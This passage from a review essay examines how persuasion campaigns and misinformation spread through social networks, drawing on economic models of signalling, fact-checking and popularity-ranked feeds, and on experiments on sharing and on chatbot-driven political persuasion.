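The manufacturer's best public plan is a trial that gives the right answer three times in four. A good result triples anyone's odds that the vaccine is safe, which raises Ruth's from 1 to 3 to even, and she gets vaccinated. A bad result divides the odds by three, which lowers Tom's from 3 to 1 to even, and he still gets vaccinated. Uptake is 100 per cent after a good result and 50 per cent after a bad one, or 75 per cent on average. A trial that always gave a good result for a safe vaccine, and did so a third of the time for an unsafe one, would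 persuade Ruth more often. But Tom would know after a bad result that the vaccine was unsafe and would refuse it, so average uptake would fall to 67 per cent.

The manufacturer would like to send good news to the Ruths and tell the Toms nothing, but choosing whom to tell first gives it little control over who hears by word of mouth. In a large random network, at most one connected cluster contains a sizeable share of the population. A message that starts outside that cluster soon runs out of people. If it starts inside, it reaches everyone there whom a chain of willing relayers connects to the starting point, so the structure of the network determines who hears it.

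Suppose the manufacturer sends either good news or nothing, and that good news, which everyone relays, reaches 80 per cent of each group. A Tom who hears nothing cannot tell whether there was no good news or he missed it. The manufacturer can therefore send good news more often without putting him off the vaccine: 94 per cent of the time if the vaccine is safe and 31 per cent if it is not. But a fifth of people miss it each time, so each person hears good news ¾ of the time if the vaccine is safe and ¼ of the time if it is not. These figures are the same as in the public trial, and average uptake is again 75 per cent.

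Zhang's proof generalises this. If believers and sceptics with the same number of neighbours are equally likely to hear each message, the sender can copy those probabilities with a public signal. A sender who cares only about average uptake therefore never does better through the network than with a public signal, and does worse if too few people hear the message. The table gives average uptake when the manufacturer sends either good news or nothing.

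| Sceptics the good news reaches | Believers the good news reaches | Average uptake |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 70% |
| 80% | 80% | 75% |
| 80% | 90% | 72% |
| 90% | 50% | 80% |
| 100% | 0 | 83% |

In the last two rows, the manufacturer does better with the network than with the public trial because sceptics hear the good news more often than believers do. Believers then draw weaker conclusions from silence, so the manufacturer can send good news more often. For the network to do better in this example, the good news must reach more than three-quarters of sceptics and a larger share of sceptics than of believers. Zhang proves the general result for an extreme case in which sceptics have very many links and believers almost none.

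If believers are at least as well connected as sceptics, the sender still prefers public signals when people mostly associate with others who share their beliefs (homophily). Messages that only believers relay then circulate mostly among believers, who needed no persuading. In Liporace (2021), people see their neighbours' signals whether or not those signals persuaded anyone. Segregated networks can help the sender in that model, and strategies that exploit the network do better when one group is especially hard to persuade.

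### Campaigns that dislike risk or need a majority

A campaign may care about risk as well as average uptake. The public trial leads to uptake of either 100 or 50 per cent, with equal chances. The network plan that reaches 80 per cent of each group leads to 90 per cent uptake five times in eight and 50 per cent otherwise. Both average 75 per cent, but the network plan has a narrower range, so a risk-averse campaign would choose it.

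A sender who needs only a certain level of support may also prefer the network. Suppose the manufacturer needs 60 per cent uptake. Its best public plan succeeds two times in three. It could instead circulate a lukewarm report through the network, always doing so if the vaccine is unsafe and one time in three if it is safe. The report leaves Tom just willing to have the vaccine, and he passes it on, but it does not persuade Ruth. If it reaches three-quarters of people like Ruth, the rest have reason to treat hearing nothing as good news, and their odds that the vaccine is safe rise to even. Whether or not the vaccine is safe, at least 62.5 per cent of people then have it, so the manufacturer always succeeds.

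This plan works only if believers have enough links to carry the report to most sceptics. Zhang's revised abstract likewise emphasises how well connected the less sceptical people are. Sceptics must also reason correctly about messages they never saw, which Pogorelskiy and Shum's participants did not do. If the Ruths drew no conclusion from hearing nothing, uptake would stay at 50 per cent whenever the report went out.

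Even if nobody drew conclusions from silence, public signals would still produce higher average uptake. The manufacturer could announce good news whenever the vaccine was safe and a third of the time when it was not, and otherwise say nothing. Average uptake would then be 83 per cent with a public announcement and 77 per cent through a network that reached 80 per cent of each group.

Zhang's model allows only one message at a time. If a sceptic and a believer receive different messages and each would change the other's mind, the model may have no equilibrium, because relaying a message can lead a person to receive news that makes her regret relaying it. The restriction to one message is a serious gap because most political campaigns have opponents.

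### When people must choose to listen

Public signals in Zhang's model reach everyone for free. In Egorov and Sonin's *Persuasion on Networks* (2020), people must either spend money or attention to get the sender's signal directly or hope to hear it from a neighbour. Neighbours pass it on with a fixed probability, whether or not it persuaded them.

When listening takes effort, the sender can't slant the signal as far. Suppose a sceptic like Ruth knows that good news always appears if the vaccine is safe and appears a third of the time if it is not. Good news leaves her indifferent between accepting and refusing the vaccine, so the signal doesn't help her choose correctly more often, and she has no reason to make the effort to hear it. If she will listen only when doing so raises her chance of choosing correctly by at least ten percentage points, good news about an unsafe vaccine can appear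 at most 20 per cent of the time. If a neighbour might tell her anyway, the sender must slant the signal even less to get her to listen herself.

A sender can therefore do better by targeting people at the edge of a network than at its centre. Suppose there are three Ruths in a line, each of whom passes the signal to a neighbour half the time, and the sender shares their prior. If only the middle one subscribes, the signal can carry the full 20 per cent slant, and on average 0.8 of the three have the vaccine. If the two at the ends subscribe, the slant must fall to about 16 per cent, because each might have heard from the other through the middle. But the middle one now has two chances to hear, and the average rises to 1.0. Sonin, in *Authoritarian Propaganda and Social Networks*, finds the same possible advantage in targeting peripheral citizens when a regime censors the news. Kerman and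 Tenev (2024), in *Pitfalls of Information Spillovers in Persuasion*, find that the sender's gain can rise and fall as a network becomes denser, even when all receivers are alike and see their neighbours' messages perfectly.

In Zhang's model, the network delivers the campaign's message, and its main fault is that it misses some people. In Egorov and Sonin's model, people can also rely on the network instead of listening to the sender, so a campaign can lose direct listeners because word of mouth works well.

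### What generative AI changes in these models

A Bayesian reader does not become easier to persuade just because messages become cheaper to produce. Ruth believes good news because she knows it would seldom appear if the vaccine were unsafe. If a sender can produce a convincing report at no cost whether or not the vaccine is safe, and has not committed to a reporting policy, he will always produce one, and she should learn nothing from it. Cheap text helps a sender more if readers don't allow for how easily he could have written it. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius include naive voters of this kind in *AI and Social Media* (2025). Two parties reach voters with digital advertisements that AI can write and target, and incorrect information can convince the naive ones. This makes the advertisements more effective, the electorate becomes more polarised, and the parties respond with more polarising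 policies.

Cheaper messages could also let a campaign reach more people directly. Zhang's results assume that seeds are a small part of the population. A sender who could seed every sceptic would get the best possible outcome, which is 83 per cent uptake in the example. But AI lowers the cost of writing a message much more than the cost of getting someone to read it. Zhang points out that social media companies sell targeted advertising by auction, so a campaign that wants a wide audience must keep outbidding others.

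Fitting messages to each reader's prior has the same limit. The manufacturer would send the Ruths good news as often as they would believe it and send the Toms nothing, which raises average uptake from 75 to 83 per cent. The gain disappears if the Ruths pass everything on to the Toms, who would then notice when good news was missing. Targeting therefore works best on people who do not talk to one another, and a campaign that relies on relaying loses part of the benefit of targeting.

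The effect of fake accounts that pose as people depends on the model. In Zhang's, a message is equally convincing whoever passes it on, so fake accounts add only reach, by relaying messages that persuaded nobody. In Bloch and colleagues' model, listeners who knew about the fake accounts would treat them as biased sources and might block true warnings along with false ones. In Acemoglu and colleagues' approval model, fake accounts could also supply approval. With the payoffs used earlier, and if the other Ruths shared the "unsafe" article, Ruth would share it even in front of the Toms once her followers included more than two-sevenths as many fake accounts as real users. The fake accounts would have to reshare everything, and she would have to believe they were people.

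### How far AI has moved people's views

AI chatbots can change political attitudes more than campaign advertisements do, at least when people agree to talk to them. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran the first of two survey experiments in August 2025 with 12,988 people. Some chatted with one of four AI models, typically for seven turns, while others watched either a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds or something unrelated. Chen and colleagues measured attitudes immediately afterwards. The chatbots raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points on average, and the video raised it by 13.5. The chatbots raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 14 points, compared with an estimated 6 for a video tested in an earlier study. The chatbot wrote about 600 words in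 a typical conversation, so its larger effect may be partly due to the longer and more interactive message rather than to AI itself.

Outside such surveys, people may never have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service that 3,160 people used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's existing view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, one openly persuasive conversation at the end moved them by 0.36. In a vote, these shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the first is too small to distinguish from zero.

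Velez and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to exposure. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income, and even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40 per cent never did. But exposure doesn't explain the whole gap. If the entire effect came from the 60 per cent who had such a conversation, it moved them by about 0.057 standard deviations, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument, and the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation before it could fade. In a separate test, they paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. The effect on attitudes was 0.17 standard deviations at first and 0.10 three weeks later.

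The evidence on tailoring messages to the reader is mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews studies in which messages tailored to people's personality or values did better than generic ones, and large studies in which targeting added little to a strong generic prompt. It also cites a study in which the effect of deceptive AI-written arguments depended on how the argument related to the reader's prior stance. The models would predict this dependence, but the finding does not show that a campaign could choose the right argument for each reader.

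### From a changed belief to a share

The experiments measured whether messages persuaded people, but not whether those people shared them. Zhang's model assumes that everyone who is persuaded relays the message. The seven studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) measured outcomes ranging from attitudes to intentions and compliance, which may not be equally close to behaviour. In experiments that *Sensed but Not Told* describes, changing a chatbot's emotional language or personality altered people's trust and empathy, but did not consistently change whether they gave to charity.

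A large gain in persuasion can produce a much smaller gain in forwarding, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that a message normally persuades 30 per cent of recipients, and that 5 per cent of those it persuades forward it, as do 1 per cent of the rest. Then 2.2 per cent of recipients forward it, and a cascade needs more than 45 followers per person on average. Persuading another 21 per cent of recipients, as the open conversation did, would lower this threshold to 33. Persuading another 1 per cent, as the stealthy chatbot may have done, would lower it by less than one follower.

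The calculation also assumes that a message persuades each new reader as well as it did the last. Zhang's model assumes this too, because people in it pass on the signal unchanged. Someone won over by a long conversation may have been persuaded by the replies to her objections. She usually passes on something much shorter, such as a post or a link, and her followers don't get replies to their own objections.

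## What changes when people can check a story or see several?

In most of the models so far, people have only their priors and one story to go on. Checking the story or comparing it with others gives them better evidence, but false stories can still spread. People stop checking once they think someone else probably has, and a feed of popular stories can mislead even users who know how the platform chose them.

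### Why people stop checking

Papanastasiou (2020), in *Fake News Propagation and Detection*, studies people who want to share only truthful articles. An article reaches one person at a time, and each can share it, block it, or check it first. Georgiadis (2021), in *Detection of Fake News in Tree Propagation Networks*, restates the model and sets out its payoffs. A person gains 1 if she shares a truthful article or blocks a fake (an article that contains misinformation), and 0 if she gets it wrong. A check always reveals whether the article is truthful, so checking gives her 1 − K, where K is the cost of checking and is below ½.

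If she believes the article is fake with probability f, sharing is worth 1 − f, blocking is worth f, and checking is worth 1 − K. She therefore shares without checking if f is below K, blocks without checking if f is above 1 − K, and checks if f is in between.

She also knows that everyone before her shared the article, but not whether they checked it. A truthful article gets past people who check and people who share blindly, whereas a fake gets past only the second group. Each earlier share therefore multiplies the odds that the article is a fake by

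(chance of sharing blindly) / (chance of sharing blindly + chance of checking).

Suppose half the population are Ruths and half are Toms, checking lowers a reader's payoff by 0.3, and two thirds of the outlet's articles are truthful. Judging only from the article, which says "unsafe", Ruth puts the chance that it is fake at 25 per cent and Tom puts it at 50 per cent. Ruth shares it without checking, and Tom checks. If the first reader shares it, the odds that it is fake halve, because only a Ruth would have shared a fake. A Tom who is second in line puts the chance at 33 per cent and still checks. A Tom who is third puts it at 20 per cent and shares it without checking, and no later reader checks either.

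One fake article in four reaches two readers like Ruth first, and everyone after them shares it. Those later shares add no evidence that the article is true, because people would have shared it either way, so the thousandth reader knows no more than the third. Each person correctly judges that the remaining risk to her is too small to justify checking, but she ignores how much her check would help everyone after her.

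| Cost of a check | Who checks | Fakes that escape |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.25 | the first reader, whoever it is | none |
| 0.25 to 0.33 | Toms in the first two places | one in four |
| 0.33 to 0.5 | a Tom in first place | one in two |

When checking costs 0.3, only readers who doubt the article's message check it. Every fake would therefore spread if no reader doubted the message, while the first reader would stop every fake if all readers doubted it.

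An outlet with a larger share of truthful articles can also spread more fakes, because its readers may check less. If only half of the outlet's articles were truthful, Ruth would put the chance of a fake at 40 per cent and Tom at 67 per cent, so both would check and no fake would get past the first reader. This helps to explain one of Papanastasiou's results about platforms that can pay for their own fact-checks. The best policy makes use of checks by users, so it does not always involve more inspection when articles are more likely to be fake.

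In a real network, a story branches. Georgiadis extends the model to a tree in which each person sees only that the people on her own branch shared the story. Every branch has a depth beyond which nobody checks. If everyone in the example has three followers, a careful Tom in second place protects only his own branch, so the chance that a fake escapes on at least one branch rises from ¼ to ½ × (1 − ⅛), or 7/16.

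If people who checked a story could show what they found, readers would not have to guess who had checked. In *False Cascades and the Cost of Truth* (Cheredina and Lukyanov, 2025), people can pay to look for proof that anyone can verify. In one version of the model, anyone who finds proof discloses it, and public beliefs start afresh from there. A mistaken consensus can break only if someone still finds it worthwhile to investigate once most people are following the crowd. Cheredina and Lukyanov assume that proof exists only for true claims, so it can convince people of a true story they had wrongly rejected but cannot directly expose a false one.

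### When the truth and a rumour compete

In *Debunking Rumors in Networks*, Merlino, Pin and Tabasso let a true and a false message spread at the same time. Their model has two groups of equal size with opposite priors, like the Ruths and the Toms. Suppose the vaccine is safe. When someone first hears either message, she chooses how hard to check it. If the check succeeds, she learns that the vaccine is safe. If it fails, she keeps the opinion she was inclined towards. She then repeats her opinion to the people she meets, who cannot tell which group she belongs to or whether she checked.

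All the Toms who hear about the issue end up with the right opinion, whether they check or not. The Ruths get there only through a successful check. How hard a Ruth tries depends on how likely she thinks she is to be wrong, and that depends on the message. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with effort, and she stops when

chance that the check fails = cost of effort / chance that she is wrong.

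Suppose each unit of effort spent checking reduces a person's payoff by 0.2, and people meet both groups equally often. A Ruth who hears "safe" now thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that she is wrong, so she checks until she has an even chance of success. A Ruth who hears "unsafe" thinks there is a 14 per cent chance that she is wrong. Because 0.14 is less than 0.2, she does not check. In the long run, two thirds of the people with an opinion hold the right one.

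The rumour survives whenever the truth does, unless checks of unwelcome messages always succeed. Both messages die out if people pass them on at a rate below the usual threshold. Above it, more frequent communication means more people hold each opinion, but the ratio between them stays the same. Merlino and colleagues conclude that social media cannot have made rumours more common relative to the truth just by making communication easier. It could have done so by leaving people less time to check. If the cost of effort in the example rises to 0.25, nobody checks and the two opinions are equally common. If it falls to about 0.17, three quarters of people hold the right one. A short burst of true messages has no lasting effect, because it does not change how much people check.

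These results require fairly strong priors. With weaker priors, people whose check failed would believe whatever they had heard first. People would then have reason to check only while the rumour was common enough to worry about, and either the rumour would almost vanish or nobody would check.

Homophily has two opposite effects on checking. If three quarters of a Ruth's meetings are with other Ruths, she hears "safe" less often and so has fewer occasions to check. The proportion of people with the right opinion falls from 67 to 60 per cent. But she also learns less from hearing "unsafe", since she would expect to hear it from Ruths whatever the truth. Her estimate of the chance that she is wrong after hearing it rises from 14 to 20 per cent, the point at which checking becomes worthwhile. If homophily increases a little further, the extra checking exactly makes up for the disagreement she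 no longer hears, and the proportion stays at 60 per cent. This exact balance is specific to the example. If there is a limit on how often checks can succeed, and people already reach it for unwelcome messages, more homophily can even increase the proportion of people who are right.

The preprint also says that partisans who never check make no difference, because other people check more to compensate. This does not hold in the example with evenly mixed groups. If a tenth of each group never checks, someone like Ruth who hears "safe" has more reason to attribute it to someone like Tom who never checks, so she checks less. The share of people with the right opinion falls from 67 to 62 per cent.

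### When producers respond to readers

Readers' habits also affect which stories are worth producing. In *Social Connectedness and Information Markets* (Kranton and McAdams, 2024), producers decide whether to pay for a high-quality story, for example by checking sources. Their revenue depends on the fraction of readers who see the story. Each reader has a small chance of seeing it directly. If she does, she gets a private impression of its quality, which is right more often than not, and shares the story with her followers if she thinks it is more likely good than bad.

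A producer gains from quality only if good stories reach more people than bad ones. Let τ be the chance of seeing a story directly, s the chance that someone who has seen it directly shares it, and d the number of people each reader follows. A reader misses the story only if she does not see it directly and none of those d people pass it on, so it reaches her with probability

1 − (1 − τ)(1 − τs)^d.

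Suppose τ is 10 per cent, half of all stories are good, and readers' impressions are right three times in four on average. Readers then share 75 per cent of the good stories they see directly and 25 per cent of the bad ones.

| People each reader follows | Readers who see a good story | Readers who see a bad story | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 17% | 12% | 4.5 points |
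| 20 | 81% | 46% | 35 points |
| 100 | 99.96% | 93% | 7 points |
| 200 | almost 100% | 99.4% | 0.6 points |

With no links, sharing cannot reward quality. With 20, sharing filters stories by quality, and a producer would spend up to 35 per cent of the income from reaching everyone to make a story good. With 200, nearly every reader follows someone who was fooled, so bad stories also reach almost everybody. Producers then have hardly any reason to invest, and as the number of links grows without limit, only those who would have made good stories anyway still do. Kranton and McAdams call this the plight of the crowd. It happens even though readers with very many links can tell good stories from bad ones almost perfectly, from the fraction of the people they follow who shared each one. Their judgement doesn't give producers a reason to invest, because producers earn money from views whether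 or not readers believe what they see.

The conclusion depends on that source of income. A producer who would lose subscribers or reputation over a bad story has another reason to invest, and Kranton and McAdams note that the threat of such losses would raise quality. In their model, readers pass on only stories they saw directly. If stories could travel further, bad ones would presumably need fewer links per person to reach everyone.

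A little misinformation from outside can increase the number of good stories. Suppose that 70 per cent of stories are good and that the accuracy of readers' impressions is spread evenly from 50 to 100 per cent. Readers share 91 per cent of the good stories they see directly and 49 per cent of the bad ones. If misinformation lowers the proportion of good stories to 60 per cent, readers become more careful and share only 84 per cent of the good stories and 36 per cent of the bad ones. With 20 links each, the advantage of a good story grows from 20 to 28 points, so more producers invest in good stories. The average story is still worse than before, and a large amount of misinformation discourages investment.

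Quality can also survive in highly connected networks if seeing stories directly takes some effort. People then rely on others to find stories, so fewer people see each story directly and some stories never spread. But if the effort is too great, nobody looks for stories.

Cisternas and Vásquez (2022), in *Misinformation in Social Media*, model producers of fakes rather than careless journalists. In their model, only users who don't check stories share fakes, and more users check when fakes become more common. As in Papanastasiou's model, people check least when they have little reason to expect a fake.

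### A feed of popular stories

Dasaratha and He show that comparing many stories on the same question can fail to protect a reader from a single false one if the platform favours popular stories. In their model, users start out undecided between two possible states and arrive one at a time. Each user finds and posts one new story. She also sees a feed of earlier stories and endorses a fixed number of them, preferring those she thinks are true. A true story is one that points to the actual state.

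The platform picks each story in the feed either by popularity or at random, and its virality weight is the chance that it picks by popularity. When it does, a story with twice the popularity is twice as likely to appear. Every story starts with one point of popularity and gains another with each endorsement.

In one of the paper's examples, 55 per cent of new stories are true, and each user sees seven stories and endorses three. The table shows the share of all popularity points that true stories hold in the long run if users endorse stories on whichever side has the majority in their feeds.

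| Virality weight | Popularity held by true stories |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.6 | 78% |
| just below 0.76 | 85% |
| 0.76 | 85% or 31% |
| 1 | 88% or 15% |

Favouring popular stories helps up to a point. An endorsement reflects all the stories that the endorser saw, so a popular story carries more information than a random one. But when the weight on popularity reaches about 0.76, a second outcome becomes possible, in which false stories dominate even though most new stories are still true.

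This happens because users' endorsements determine what later users see. Suppose true stories have only 31 per cent of the popularity points, perhaps because the first few stories were false. Each new user adds four points, one for her own story and three for her endorsements. With a weight of 0.6, her feed still contains enough randomly chosen stories that 36 per cent of the new points go to true ones on average, and their share slowly rises. With a weight of 0.9, only 27 per cent do, and their share falls. With a weight of 0.76, the figure is 31 per cent, so their share can stay the same.

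Expected accuracy therefore drops suddenly at the critical weight. Just below that weight, every platform ends up at 85 per cent, but once it is reached, some get stuck at 31 per cent. Dasaratha and He do not have a formula for how many get stuck, but they simulated feeds of six, eight and ten stories. At every weight they tried above the critical one, more than 22 per cent of platforms ended up misled. A similar rate in the example would lower expected accuracy from 85 to about 73 per cent.

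Users know how the feed works and that it may be misleading, but they cannot tell whether theirs is. Since most platforms are not misled, trusting the feed is usually sensible. In the simulations, users on misled platforms gave the truth an average probability of less than 38 per cent after seeing their feeds. When the weight is well above its critical value, users with a nearly balanced feed rely more on the story they found themselves. This caution can be strong enough that, over some ranges, a higher weight improves the average outcome, although a platform can still be misled.

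Dasaratha and He propose changing the weight over time. The platform first shows stories at random, until there are enough independent ones that true stories are almost certainly ahead. It then switches to a weight of 1, which it can do without knowing which stories are true. In the example, true stories would end up with 88 per cent of the popularity, the best that any fixed weight could achieve, with almost no risk of the bad outcome.

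The remedy relies on new stories being independent and more often true than false. A random feed reflects how many stories each side has posted, so a campaign that posted enough false stories during the random phase could put them ahead before the switch. The proof also lets the number of users grow without limit, so the random phase can be long without much effect on the result. For a news event that people discuss for two days, that phase might last for most of the discussion.

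Users in the model also can't see popularity counts, which most platforms display. Seeing the counts might not help much on a misled platform, because the most popular stories there are mostly false, while on a well-informed platform they are mostly true. True stories could therefore spread furthest on one topic and false stories on another, even on the same site with the same algorithm and equally careful users.

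### When people misjudge what their friends leave out

Users in Dasaratha and He's model allow correctly for how the platform selects stories. In *Learning from Shared News* (Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti, 2023), friends select the stories instead. Everyone receives the same amount of first-hand news of the same quality, but some friends pass on only part of theirs. People know this and update by Bayes' rule. Their beliefs can still move apart if they slightly misjudge how their friends select what to share and the news is of low enough quality.

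Selective sharing can mislead people who underestimate how much their friends hide. Suppose a vaccine is safe, and each week everyone has an even chance of seeing a report that is right 55 per cent of the time. Ruth has five friends who pass on every report saying "unsafe" and hide every report saying "safe". If she knew this, she would treat their silence as weak evidence that the vaccine is safe, and over time she would learn the truth. But if she thinks they hide less than about 77 per cent of the "safe" reports, she reads too little into their silence and, on average, moves each week towards certainty that the vaccine is unsafe. Tom, whose friends hide the "unsafe" reports, becomes certain that it is safe.

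The less accurate the reports are, the smaller the mistake needed for her to go wrong. If they are right 70 per cent of the time, she goes wrong only if she thinks her friends hide less than about 32 per cent of the "safe" ones. If they are right 51 per cent of the time, she goes wrong even if she thinks her friends hide 94 per cent, when they really hide them all. More news does not help, because she repeats the same small mistake every week. More friends of the same kind make things worse. With one such friend, her own reports count for more, so she goes wrong only if she puts the figure below 59 per cent. With twenty, she goes wrong at anything below 81 per cent.

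Bowen and colleagues find that polarisation can worsen when people have more connections, and that news aggregators can reduce it. They also find that polarisation does not require fake news or biased media, so removing those would not be enough to end it. When first-hand news is abundant, people can end up with opposite and extreme beliefs. Bowen and colleagues use the theory to interpret how American opinion on climate change has developed.

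In the example, Ruth never revises her view of her friends, although years without a single "safe" report should make her suspicious. People may be slow to develop this suspicion, as Pogorelskiy and Shum's participants were.

The two models therefore predict different kinds of failure. On Dasaratha and He's platform, everyone draws on the same pool of stories, so most users are wrong together, and this can happen even if they misunderstand nothing. In Bowen and colleagues' model, the beliefs of people with different friends move in opposite directions, but they would learn the truth if they understood what their friends left out. Telling users how selective their sources are could solve this problem, but not the shared error on Dasaratha and He's platform.

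### Which results of the one-story models survive?

Bloch and colleagues' central result is that people who care only about the truth still pass on falsehoods. This remains true in Papanastasiou's model, even though anyone can find out for certain whether an article is truthful, and in Dasaratha and He's model, even though users compare several stories.

Sharing cutoffs also remain, but they now change as a story spreads. Papanastasiou's model has two, as the approval model does, and both fall with each informative share. In the example, Ruths and Toms behave differently in the first two places and identically from the third onwards. A researcher who looked only at the later sharers of a popular story could conclude that priors do not matter, even though the earlier sharers' priors determined whether the story got that far.

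In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, users learn nothing from the fact that someone shared an article. But when people can check a story or receive private evidence about it, a share suggests that the story has passed a test. The resulting trust benefits false stories as well as true ones.

The effect of homophily is less certain when people can check stories. Separating Ruths from Toms removes the people who would have checked an article, much as it removes critics in the approval model. But people who know that they live among the like-minded may check more, and in Merlino and colleagues' model this extra checking can outweigh the loss. The approval model leaves out this second effect because its users cannot check anything.

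The models differ most on the effect of connectivity. In Hsu and colleagues' voting model, less credible news overtakes fully credible news only when the network has many links. Kranton and McAdams also find that very dense networks favour poor stories, but in their model this happens because producers stop investing in good ones. In Merlino and colleagues' model, the number of contacts does not affect the balance between truth and rumour. That model takes the two messages as given and holds the effort of checking fixed, so the harm from extra links depends on whether they change what producers make or how much time readers have to check it.

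## Do people share what they believe?

People are often willing to share headlines that they would not call accurate. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, showed about 1,000 Americans 36 political headlines taken from social media. Half of the headlines were true, and half favoured each party. One randomly chosen group said whether each headline was accurate, and the other said whether they would consider sharing it.

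| Difference between | Rated accurate | Would consider sharing |
|---|---|---|
| true and false headlines | 55.9 points | 5.9 points |
| headlines that suit the reader's party and headlines that suit the other | 10.1 points | 19.3 points |

People were randomly assigned either to judge whether headlines were accurate or to say whether they would consider sharing them. Those asked about accuracy rated 18 per cent of the false headlines that suited their party as accurate, while those asked about sharing would consider sharing 37 per cent. At least half of those intended shares must therefore have come from people who would not have called the headline accurate. One false headline announced the arrest of over 500 "migrant caravaners" with suicide vests; 16 per cent of Republicans rated it accurate, but 51 per cent would consider sharing it.

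This is hard to reconcile with the behaviour of unbiased residents in Bloch and colleagues' model, who relay a message only if they think it is at least as likely to be true as false. It is consistent with the approval model of Acemoglu and colleagues, in which Ruth shares an article she thinks is 43 per cent likely to be truthful if enough of her followers will reshare it. In that model, though, a person becomes more willing to share a story as her belief in it rises, if nothing else changes.

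In the experiment, the truth of a headline changed accuracy ratings by 56 points but sharing by only 6. At that rate, the 10-point effect of party on belief would change sharing by about 1 point, but party changed it by 19. These figures suggest that belief has little effect on sharing, but they may understate the effect because true and false headlines also differ in other ways. If the false ones are more interesting, for example, their appeal could hide much of the effect of belief.

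### Does the gap appear in other studies?

*Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* finds the same gap for headlines about the pandemic. PsyPost's *Truth sensitivity has a surprisingly minor role in misinformation susceptibility study suggests* describes four more experiments in which people could tell true headlines from false ones, but the truth of a headline had no effect on whether they would share it. In *Good news or bad news?*, a 2025 study of 53 high-school students, truth had no significant effect on sharing, but students shared cheerful headlines more than gloomy ones. With so few students, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of truth.

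The gap between what people believe and what they share also appears when they can earn money by reporting their beliefs accurately. In *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth*, Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023) showed 3,501 American Twitter users two true and two false political tweets before the 2022 midterm elections. Participants could share one tweet or none. They also estimated the chance that each tweet was true, and could earn an extra dollar for accuracy. On average they gave the true tweets a 77 per cent chance and the false ones 36 per cent. Yet among participants who saw no warning or fact-check, 30 per cent shared a true tweet and 28 per cent a false one.

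Belief and sharing are more closely linked when the same person judges a story and then decides whether to share it. In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* (2026), people who had just judged the accuracy of news items were willing to share 11 per cent of the true ones and 7 per cent of the false ones. In *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation* (2026), Chinese readers were more willing to share a false claim when they had misjudged it. In *Thinking together* (2026), 111 participants rated two false health stories, and those who judged the stories more accurately were less willing to share them, with correlations between −0.49 and −0.60.

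The order of the questions may create part of this link. Someone who has just called a story false may be embarrassed to say she would share it, or may be paying more attention to accuracy than usual. Questions about sharing may also distort answers about belief. MIT News' *Social media platforms more sharing means less caring about accuracy* reports that people judged accuracy less well when researchers also asked them about sharing, which the researchers attribute to distraction. Guriev and colleagues found no sign that people talk themselves into believing what they have shared. Participants who chose a tweet before judging it found it no more believable than those who judged it first.

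### Do people forget to think about accuracy?

Pennycook and colleagues explain the gap mainly by inattention. In their view, people care about accuracy but often don't think about it on social media, where they focus on pleasing followers or showing which group they belong to. In the team's survey of 401 Americans, respondents said accuracy mattered much more in deciding what to share than whether the content was surprising, funny, interesting or in line with their politics.

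*Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* describes two experiments, with 727 and 780 people, in which some participants rated the accuracy of a single non-political headline before the sharing task. The paper explains that this should have little effect on people who already know a story is false and want to share it anyway. The rating made the difference in sharing between true and false headlines 2.0 and 2.4 times as large, respectively, and sharing fell most for the least plausible headlines. But the difference was small to begin with, so people were still willing to share many false headlines.

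Another experiment, with 710 people, tried to measure how much sharing of false headlines is due to inattention. Some participants had to judge each headline's accuracy immediately before deciding whether to share it. This reduced sharing of false headlines by 51 per cent, which Pennycook and colleagues attributed to inattention. They attributed another 33 per cent of the original sharing to confusion, meaning that people shared headlines they wrongly thought were accurate. The remaining 16 per cent came from people who shared headlines they had just judged inaccurate.

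The figure for inattention may be too high, because having to judge every headline does more than draw attention to accuracy. Guriev and colleagues had one group judge all four tweets before sharing. This cut the sharing of false tweets by 14 percentage points, or about half, almost the same proportion. They attribute this partly to the effort of answering, which put people off sharing anything, and partly to a greater concern for reputation. Inattention to accuracy and inattention to reputation may be hard to separate, since one reason to care about accuracy is that followers may notice a mistake.

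If people are inattentive to accuracy, the models are wrong about how priors affect sharing. In the approval model, a user who forgot about accuracy would ignore the payoffs that depend on whether the article is truthful and weigh only expected reshares against expected dislikes. The decision would then depend on the followers' priors but not the user's own. If most of Tom's followers were Ruths, he would share the "unsafe" article, even though he would have called it misinformation if asked.

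### Would the story matter if it were true?

A person may also share an unlikely story because it would be important if true. People tend to rate fake headlines as less accurate than true ones but more interesting if true, and they are more willing to share headlines that they rate higher on either measure. This could explain why true and false headlines attract similar amounts of sharing even though people believe the true ones far more.

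The approval model can easily include this motive. With the payoffs used earlier, a user who expects no reactions shares an article only if she thinks it more likely than not to be truthful. Suppose she considers vaccine warnings so important that sharing a truthful one brings her four times the earlier payoff. She is then indifferent about sharing a warning that has a one in five chance of being truthful. Tom gives the "unsafe" article exactly this chance, so if the payoff were slightly higher, he would share it despite thinking it probably false. His belief still matters, because he would not share the article if he thought it much less likely to be truthful.

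This also changes how to interpret the 16 per cent of shares that Pennycook and colleagues attribute to preference. When the question is yes-or-no, a person who calls a headline inaccurate may be certain that it is false, or may think it has a 20 per cent chance of being true and is worth passing on just in case.

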